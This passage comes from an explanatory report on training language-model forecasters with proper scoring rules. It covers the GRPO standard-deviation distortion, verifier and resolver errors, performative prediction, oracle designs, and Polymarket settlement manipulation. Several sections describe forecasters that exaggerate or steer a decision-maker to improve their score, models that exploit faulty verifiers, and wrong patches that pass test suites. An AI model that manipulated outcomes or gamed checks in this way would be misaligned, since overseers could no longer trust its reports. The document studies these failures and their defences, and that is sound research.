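When the event happens, the highest forecast gains the most, even though 0.7 was the best forecast anyone could have made. The honest forecast of 0.7 does best only on average, as a strictly proper rule guarantees. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 tie on average because they are equally far from 0.7.

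As with the Paris forecasts, that average becomes clear only over many questions, because luck affects each outcome. Sampling more attempts per question doesn't help, because every attempt in a group is scored against the same outcome.

GRPO's use of every attempt also matters. If a developer kept only the best-scoring attempt on each question and trained the model to imitate it, the model would imitate the 0.9 forecast whenever the event happened and the 0.2 forecast whenever it didn't, but never the honest forecast.

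### A small change that ruins the forecasts

After subtracting the group's average reward, the original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so that advantages have a similar size on every question. This division is harmful in forecasting, though it may be harmless in mathematics.

In the group above, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.24 if the event happens and 0.29 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a No less weight than a Yes. The average advantages for 0.5 and 0.9, which were equal before the division, become about 0.15 and 0.25. The honest forecast still has the highest average advantage, 0.36.

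Suppose training has nudged the model upwards, and its next four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Without the division, the honest forecast of 0.7 still has the highest average advantage and 0.9 the lowest. With the division, 0.9 has the highest, at +0.38, and 0.7 gets −0.03, so the algorithm now trains the model away from the honest forecast.

The distortion feeds on itself. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division in effect weights each outcome by one over the spread of rewards under that outcome. When forecasts cluster tightly around a value p, the spread after a Yes is to the spread after a No as 1 − p is to p. This is true of any smooth proper rule, because the slopes of its two rewards must cancel at the honest report. If q is the true probability, the model is then trained towards a forecast whose odds are

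q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p).

For a model that honestly reports 70%, this comes to odds of 49/9, or a forecast of 84%. Once the model has moved to 84%, the target becomes 93%. When q is above one half, the target is always higher than the current forecast, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the top of the scale.

Bereket and Leskovec found this in an experiment. They used the logarithmic score to train a minimal model that could report any of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. The training set had 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of Yes answers. With the division, the model learned to report 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. Its forecasts matched the true rates when the division was removed.

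Expected calibration error is the usual measure of such a mismatch. It is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency when forecasts are grouped into ranges, usually ten. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Yet both versions put 75% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

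Bereket and Leskovec then trained a small language model on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In the run with the division, the model's score on validation data began to fall early, and they let training continue to see where it would end. The 0.292 figure therefore shows where training leads more than what a careful developer would deploy.

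Leaving out the division fixes this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed doing so for a different reason, because the division gives some questions more weight than others. The resulting variant is called Dr. GRPO. Subtracting the average can stay, because it makes the expected update slightly smaller without changing its direction.

### Learning from the news

*Future-as-Label*, the forecasting project introduced in the first section, appeared in January 2026. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. For each question, they chose a cutoff date and "masked" the predictor by restricting it to articles published by that date. Every event resolved after the model's original training data ended, so the answer couldn't have been in that data.

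The frozen resolver was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence. The predictor made four attempts at each question. Each attempt's reward was its logarithmic score minus the group's average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people at Metaculus. Taking the median of seven attempts by the untrained model lowered it only to 0.239, and a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The tests used past events, so the results depend on the mask hiding all information that would reveal the outcomes.

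The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model was hardly better than no forecast at all. Its calibration error was 0.2175. Shifting the forecasts in each range to match how often the events happened would have cut its Brier score by at least 0.2175², or 0.047, about 70% of the improvement from training. That correction requires data on how far off the forecasts were, but no better understanding of the news. Turtel and colleagues didn't compare their model with a recalibrated version of the original, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning about the world and how much from making less confident forecasts.

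They also have a commercial interest in the answer, because all four work at Lightning Rod Labs, which calls *Future-as-Label* its "core proprietary methodology". But they have published the training data and the trained model, so others can check their work.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier project led by Turtel, the best trained model did worse than the market. It scored 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, averaging seven attempts, while the market scored 0.151.

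One shortcut around that gap is to train on the market price instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this with 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and small models trained this way beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. If the price in the worked example were 0.7, the model could immediately receive the averages in the last column of the table, without needing many questions for luck to average out. But the model then does best by matching the market, so where the market is wrong, it learns the mistake.

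### Five rules with the same ideal report

The choice of strictly proper rule for the reward matters, even though all such rules have the same ideal report. A model in training rarely produces that report, and the rule determines which of its imperfect attempts the algorithm reinforces.

In the worked group, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 tie under the Brier reward, each with an average advantage of +0.04. Under the logarithmic reward, the honest forecast still comes first, but 0.5 averages +0.12 and 0.9 only +0.05, because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If a group contained only 0.5 and 0.9, the Brier reward would on average leave the model unchanged, and the logarithmic reward would move it towards 0.5.

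In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in practice. They trained five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested each version on 965 others. The rewards were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the "beta family", which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Errors count most at low probabilities under Beta(2,8) and near one half under Beta(8,8). Lower is better in every column of the table except the last, which gives the length of the model's answers.

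| Reward used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

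All five versions beat the original, but they differ in calibration and answer length. The version trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst calibration of the five, and its answers were about seven times as long as those of the version trained with the spherical rule. One plausible reason for the poor calibration is that only 27% of the training events happened. Many of the true probabilities were presumably low, and Beta(8,8) gives little weight to errors at low probabilities.

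The versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores reached almost the same accuracy but improved in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each version's improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information (forecasts that track real differences between events) and less noise (scatter unrelated to outcomes). The Brier version gained more information, while the logarithmic version had less noise. A developer who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier version, since averaging reduces noise, and one who acts on single forecasts might prefer the logarithmic version.

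Each row of the table comes from one training run with one seed, the number that fixes the random draws. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three seeds each, the order on the Brier score reversed, with averages of 0.1651 and 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the original gap between the two rules, so that gap is no evidence that either rule scores better. The difference in information and noise reappeared, which makes it more believable, though it still comes from one model and one dataset. The poor result for Beta(8,8) is probably real too, because its calibration error is well above that of any of the six repeated runs, but nobody has repeated that run.

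Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs. The other two are Ville Satopää of the business school INSEAD and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, whose research made superforecasters famous. The company's involvement matters less here, since it has no obvious stake in which rule performs best.

### Training the search as well

In all these projects, somebody else had gathered the evidence before the model saw the question, so training could teach the model to read evidence but not to find it. *FutureWorld* (2026) criticizes this reliance on pre-gathered evidence in the earlier Polymarket work and in a system from Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters and described its methods in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

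*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) trains one agent to do both. The agent can search a news archive, read articles and run short programs before it reports its probabilities. It forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome, and each time the archive contains only articles published by then. The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. The agent makes 16 attempts at each combination, and the reward combines the Brier score with small penalties for badly formatted output.

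Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the options. This score runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the Brier scores above. On 230 later events from the same source, training reduced the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of events where the agent's top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a separate benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. This brought a mid-sized open model close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools, but it was still well behind the crowd. On the first set of events, the agent typically gave the correct answer about two thirds of the probability the crowd did.

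Training the agent on several forecast dates per event helped. An agent trained on a single date per event scored 0.668, and the full version's advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates add new situations to learn from but no new outcomes. If a surprising candidate wins an election, every forecast about that election is scored against that same result. Letting the agent keep a notebook between dates didn't help, probably because the algorithm never credits a note for improving later forecasts.

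#### What the agent learned

Ye and colleagues also ran the comparison that *Future-as-Label* lacks. They saved the articles the agent found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each collection without searching further. Every model did better with the trained agent's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions of the agent were given the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of the 0.06 advantage remained when neither version had any articles, which suggests that much of what the agent learned was how confident to be in general.

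Ye and colleagues also compared their agent with an earlier recipe from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains a model on questions that other language models write from news articles. In their reproduction, that recipe scored 0.765 on the Polymarket events, worse than the untrained model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the recipe teaches a model to give one answer and a confidence, and Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. On FutureX, the recipe improved on the untrained model.

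The final experiment put the division by the standard deviation back in. After 39 training steps, the agent scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, and a repeat with the logarithmic reward gave a similar gap. With the division, training made the agent worse than it was at the start, though the accuracy of its top choice hardly changed. The division seems to matter far more in such training than the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores.

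Ye and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and Amazon rather than at a forecasting company, so their work gives some independent support to the basic claim that training on outcomes can produce better forecasters.

### Why training presses harder than selection

Selection chooses among behaviours that already exist. Suppose a score favours a bad habit, and ten agents each show it in about 1% of their answers. Picking the top scorer might yield an agent that shows it in 2%.

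Each training update changes the agent that produces the next answers, so a small advantage compounds. If a habit starts in 1% of answers and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1, it reaches 54% of answers after 50 updates and 99% after 100. Real training is noisier, but the effect of dividing by the standard deviation compounded in much the same way. The division would have changed almost nothing in the ranking of the four forecasts in the first group, where 0.7 came first and 0.2 last either way, but training with it drove Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts to 0.01 and 0.99.

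*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can earn reward without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. A guess on a yes-or-no question is often right, and when it is, GRPO reinforces every token that came before it, including any faulty argument. Reading the argument may not expose the fault, because an agent's steps can look coherent without supporting its conclusion, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

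A developer can use a KL penalty to slow the model's drift towards any habit, good or bad. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison of scoring rules because it pulls the model away from the honest report and towards its old answers. Ye and colleagues also left it out. Omitting it is reasonable when the scoring rule is proper and the outcomes are accurate. It is riskier with a verifier that accepts wrong answers, because the model is then free to learn how to produce them.

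The other safeguard is to test the model on questions kept out of training, and to stop when its score on them gets worse. This would have caught the faulty division. It can't catch a faulty resolver if the same resolver also marks the test, since an agent that had learned the resolver's mistakes would score well on both. *Future-as-Label* includes a check for this. Gemini settled the outcomes for the training questions and for one test set of 500, but the Metaculus questions came from outside that process. The Brier score improved by 0.045 on the Gemini test set and by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions. If the model had mainly learned Gemini's mistakes, we would expect the larger improvement on the Gemini test set.

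## When the forecast or the forecaster changes the outcome

The models in the previous section trained on past events, so their forecasts could not change the outcomes. Once an agent is in use, people who read its forecasts may act on them, and some may have money on the result.

The truth is exogenous if the recorded outcome would have the same probability whatever the agent reported or did. This condition is causal, so reports and outcomes can still be correlated. A good weather forecaster's reports correlate strongly with rain, but giving a 0.2 chance of rain this morning instead of 0.9 would not have stopped the rain.

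Exogeneity can fail in three ways. Readers can react to a published forecast and so change the event, as investors do in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model of a company's profits. Someone with a stake in the result can change the event on purpose. Someone can also change the measurement without changing the event.

If the forecaster or its owner interferes with the outcome, the forecaster's score no longer measures foresight. For a forecaster that had no part in the interference, the outcome is still exogenous and honest reporting is still the best strategy, but the score now depends partly on how well the forecaster predicts other people's interference.

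### A forecast that helps itself come true

Suppose an agent publishes a forecast p of the probability that a charity will reach its fundraising target. Donors give more readily to a campaign they expect to succeed, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. The only forecast that is still correct after people read it is 2/3, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and forecasting that influences what it predicts is called performative prediction.

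The expected Brier score is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), a penalty for misreporting plus a penalty from uncertainty. But the true probability q now depends on the agent's report p.

| Announcement | Resulting probability | Penalty for misreporting | Penalty from uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
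| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Announcing 1 is a misreport, since the campaign still has a 10% chance of failing, but the misreport worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while the more predictable outcome improves it by 0.13. A strictly proper rule therefore rewards the agent for exaggerating and for making the world more predictable. The rule also doesn't take into account whether the charity succeeds. Even announcing 0, which discourages donors, scores better than the honest report.

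An agent could come to do this without anyone designing it to, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might publish forecasts from many agents and keep the best scorers, which in the charity example would favour the agents that exaggerate. Or a model trained only on past events might learn to pursue a good score, and then learn in use that its forecasts can change the outcome. These are conjectures about how development could go wrong, not observations of forecasters in use.

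### Why the best report is rarely the honest one

Social scientists once argued about whether a public prediction could be correct at all. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the doubts to Morgenstern in 1928 and the answer to work by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon in 1954. This work showed that if an event's probability varies continuously with the announced probability, there is a self-consistent prediction, meaning one that equals the probability that results from announcing it. On a graph of the event's probability against the announced probability, a continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

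That leaves the question of whether a forecaster has any reason to report it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that in general it does not. For a yes-or-no question, the reason follows from the tangent-line construction in the section on scoring rules. Write f(p) for the event's probability after the agent announces p. The agent's expected reward is

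G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p).

If the agent raises p slightly, the reward changes at the rate

(f(p) − p)G″(p) + f′(p)G′(p),

where G″ measures how sharply the curve G bends and f′ is the forecast's influence, 0.7 in the charity example. At an honest report f(p) equals p, so the first term is zero. The second term is the gain from moving the event. It disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version, for any number of outcomes. If nature draws f at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between the extremes is the best report.

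The same expression limits how dishonest the best report can be. Unless that report is 0 or 1, the two terms must cancel, and under the Brier score this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

Since p differs from ½ by at most ½, the gap between the report and the truth is at most half the influence. The same limit holds for reports of 0 and 1, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of up to 0.1. If the charity forecast had an influence of 0.2 and the same fixed point of 2/3, the best report would be 0.72 and the true probability 0.68. The agent would gain only 0.002 more in expected Brier score than by reporting honestly. When the influence is constant and above 0.5, the best report is always 0 or 1.

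Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random environments for questions with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. Sizeable errors are therefore common in their toy model, but the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events.

#### Changing the rule or the training

A different proper rule can shrink the error on yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues use a curve whose slope grows exponentially, G′(p) = e^(kp), so that G′/G″ is 1/k everywhere. In the charity example with k = 70, the best report is 0.70 and the true probability is 0.69. But the rule penalizes a small error over 100,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is ½, so training on this rule would give a model almost no incentive to be accurate near ½. They prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee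 has some version of this defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

There may also be several honest answers. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the readers' response would make that probability correct. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09 under the Brier score, so the agent has no reason to prefer 10%, which would make a run less likely.

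Developers can also remove the incentive by changing how the agent learns. They announce a forecast, observe how often the event happens, then train the agent to match that frequency as if it were fixed, so the agent gets no credit for moving the event. In the charity example, announcing 0.5 produces a frequency of 0.55, announcing 0.55 produces 0.585, and the sequence approaches 2/3. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the sequence reaches. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 70% leads to 90%.

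### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle design includes a truth oracle, which scores an AI when nobody reads its answer. Otherwise, the AI gets zero reward and shuts down before people see the answer. Its reward therefore never depends on how readers react, and a proper scoring rule leads it to report what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

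The main drawback is that people who read the forecast are no longer in the situation it describes. Suppose the charity would have a 40% chance of success without any announcement. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 40%, donors read this, and the chance becomes 48%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

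Heitzig considers this a basic flaw, because anybody who asks the question already knows that they will read the answer. The objection holds if the goal is to predict what will happen next. But a charity deciding whether it needs to run more advertisements might still want to know its chances without the forecast's influence. Tests on past events have the same restriction, since nobody read the model's forecast before those events either.

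The AI also learns slowly under this design. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the AI gets one scored outcome per hundred questions. After hiding an answer, the operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question and read its reply, because the first AI might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

### Making forecasters compete

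Hudson's approach starts by asking forecasters what would happen under each action a decision-maker might take. If a forecast affects the event only through the decision-maker's choice, then a forecast for a given action no longer changes what would happen under that action. But the forecaster can now influence which action the decision-maker takes.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker can choose plan A, which succeeds half the time, or plan B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest about both plans, the decision-maker picks A, and the forecaster expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. If the forecaster is honest about B but claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks B. The forecaster's expected penalty then falls to 0.56, because B usually fails and its outcome is easier to predict.

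Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's own. They all face the same event, so none gains an advantage by making it more predictable. The decision-maker also agrees in advance to believe the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster falsely says that A succeeds 20% of the time and the other truthfully says 50%, the decision-maker still picks A, and the liar does worse by 0.22 on average. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it.

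The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make mistakes, and believing the more favourable forecast could lead the decision-maker to choose whichever plan a forecaster has overestimated. Two copies of one language model may also make the same errors, and neither would have a reason to correct them. The method doesn't score forecasts about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, so it gives only a weak incentive to be honest about them. Hudson reports that competition prevented manipulation in a toy environment and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

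### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, but worries about how an agent chooses among several self-consistent answers, each of which would be accurate if the agent gave it. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the reply. If 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, the agent partly decides the startup's future by picking one.

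Heitzig's agent follows a rule that fully determines which set of probabilities it reports. Readers might take seriously the whole set or any part of it, and each reaction leads to some probability of success. The set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that these reactions can produce. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is a smallest such set, and the agent reports that one. To find it, a program starts with the probability of success if the agent declines to answer, then keeps adding the probabilities that would follow from announcing any part of the set so far.

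In the charity example, an agent that must report a continuous range reports 0.4 to 2/3. If the agent refuses to answer, the probability is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 raises it to 0.48, announcing 0.48 raises it to 0.536, and repeating this process brings it ever closer to 2/3. This simple result requires that higher announcements never lower the probability, and that announcing a range never produces a probability outside those that its individual values would produce.

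The startup example violates the last condition. Starting from a probability of 0.4, its smallest set is a block from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus some isolated points above it, and it omits 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that includes every self-consistent number gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder.

#### The link to Scientist AI

Heitzig presents the method as an addition to Scientist AI, a design for AI that predicts without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a Predictor and a Scaffold. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what its published predictions cause. They also must not use prediction errors measured after release to choose between saved versions, because that would favour versions that steer events. The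 Scaffold is ordinary code that decides what to publish.

The Predictor can estimate what would follow from publishing each possible answer. If several answers would come true once published, the Scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig would replace that choice with the smallest self-consistent set.

Removing the choice may not be an improvement. If one forecast would cause a bank run and another would prevent it, most people would probably want the Scaffold to pick the second. Heitzig's rule is more attractive when nobody trusts the criteria or can agree on them. The two proposals also aren't fully compatible, because Bengio's Scaffold publishes a single output. Both need estimates of how people would react to many announcements, but only the estimate for the announcement actually made can be checked. Bengio and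 colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but they haven't specified a complete system to test.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

All these remedies deal with the effects of publishing a forecast. They don't stop a person from betting on an event and then making it happen.

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) argue that some traders bought these contracts and then traded Bitcoin in the last seconds of the window to make their side win.

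The resolver takes its price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. This protects against a faulty reading from any one exchange, but a trader who moves the price on a large exchange can still move the combined price, because other traders quickly close the gaps between exchanges. The resolver then correctly records a price that the trader has moved.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch. The gap between purchases and sales in the final ten seconds grew by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the two sides had nearly even chances just before the end, where a push would matter most. About a quarter of the price movement in those close finishes reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by news should have lasted.

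They then labelled about 1,600 windows as manipulated because late trading was unusually heavy. When that trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. An honest forecaster would have looked badly overconfident in those windows. But a large late order can overturn a result whatever the trader's purpose, so the 34% figure is better evidence of the orders' effect than of the traders' intent.

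#### Evidence of intent

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A trader who has sold contracts might buy or sell Bitcoin to offset the risk, and would have the most reason to do so when the result is close. Dai and colleagues reply that heavy late trading also overturned contracts that were nearly decided, when little risk was left to hedge. They add that a hedger would normally build up a position gradually, not in one burst.

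Dai and colleagues identify 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 Polymarket accounts. In the manipulated windows, these accounts made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. In the other windows, the suspected manipulators broke even. The public blockchain shows who held the contracts but not who placed the orders on Binance, and the researchers acknowledge that they infer manipulation from profits. Some of the 821 may have been lucky, just as the top scorer among 100 equally good agents looks more skilled than the rest.

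In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The unusual trading largely disappeared. The same method had flagged 921 accounts in the 79 days before the change, and their profits fell from $7.4 million in that period to $8,000 in the 79 days after it. We would expect some fall in any group chosen for its past profits, so the drop in unusual trading is stronger evidence than the drop in profits. Even the drop in trading doesn't rule out hedging, because averaging also leaves hedgers with less risk to offset in the last few seconds.

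Late trading changed when the contract launched and again when its rule changed. Deliberate manipulation is the best explanation so far, but nobody has shown that any particular account holder did it. A longer window may also discourage manipulation. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same settlement rule, late trading rose by only about 7% and the price didn't reverse.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

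The suspected tampering in Paris would have changed the temperature reading but not the weather. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the fullest account of the second spike. On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. This drop would fit warm air reaching the instruments better than a fault in the thermometer alone.

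Météo-France, the national weather service, sent technicians to inspect the station before complaining to the police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company monitors the station for insurance contracts, told Insurance Journal that there had been "a data manipulation".

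Betting on the contracts for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each contract drew more than double the usual volume for April. According to NPR, the trader who profited from the second spike had placed a bet 20 times larger than usual and later deleted the account.

The readings, the bets and the complaint are documented. Tampering is a well-supported allegation, which the police were still investigating in late April. The reports don't establish who interfered with the sensor, if anybody did, or whether the winning traders were involved. Euronews (2026) dates the second spike to 19 April, apparently by mistake. The other reports give 15 April, and 19 April is the day Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to Le Bourget.

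That move replaced one thermometer with another, so the result still depends on a single instrument. Comparing several stations would be a better defence, since no other station in the area recorded the second spike. The question also made tampering easy, because a few minutes of heat can set a daily maximum. By contrast, five extra degrees for half an hour would raise a 24-hour average by only 0.1 °C.

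## When the checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones

Many researchers have seen verifiers as a source of reward that a model can't game. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and trace this view to some of the field's best-known work. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularised RLVR, chose rule-based rewards partly for their resistance to gaming. Cui and colleagues, who developed the PRIME training method, called exact matching against a known answer unhackable.

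Gupta and Joshi reply that a verifier is a program with faults of its own. One that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. A model can benefit from a verifier's faults without interfering with it, just by giving wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because training makes every accepted answer more likely, right or wrong.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate, or FNR, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is

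J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so only the gap J between the verifier's true positive rate and its false positive rate (FPR) matters. If a share s of the attempts is right, the average reward is FPR + sJ. Subtracting this average gives right attempts an average advantage of (1 − s)J and wrong ones −sJ. A perfect verifier would give 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

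For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has a J of 0.6. Right answers get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.1. If 40% of the attempts are right, the group average is 0.34 and the advantages are +0.36 and −0.24. With a perfect verifier they would be +0.6 and −0.4, so the model still learns in the right direction, but at 60% of the strength.

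Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where such training leads. They include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which ruined the forecasts in the section on training. It does less harm here because a question has the same right answer on every attempt, so the division changes how much the question counts but not the direction of learning. If w is the share of wrong answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then w changes at the rate

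−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

When J is above zero, training eliminates wrong answers, and noise only slows this down. When J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the model drifts. When J is below zero, wrong answers replace right ones. For example, a verifier that accepts 50% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so more training makes the model worse. The rate is also zero when w is 1, because the model then produces no right answers for the algorithm to reinforce.

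Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it reached only 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So J alone doesn't determine the score, even when errors are random. Longer training may not close the gap if the developer uses a KL penalty, because a model trained on a weaker signal then settles closer to the original model.

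### Which way each kind of verifier errs

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes error rates for three verifiers of mathematical answers, and J can be calculated directly from these rates. The rates for the first two verifiers come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and those for the third come from answers that researchers had deliberately corrupted.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
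|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

When answer matchers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the mathematical answers these programs accept are right, but that the programs accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. Xin found that acceptance also depended heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used mathematical verifiers, tested on correct answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case even a flawless matcher rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one in the key.

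Test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, by a factor of 80, and the measured success of language models fell by as much as 28.9%. Rajan built an automated attacker for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

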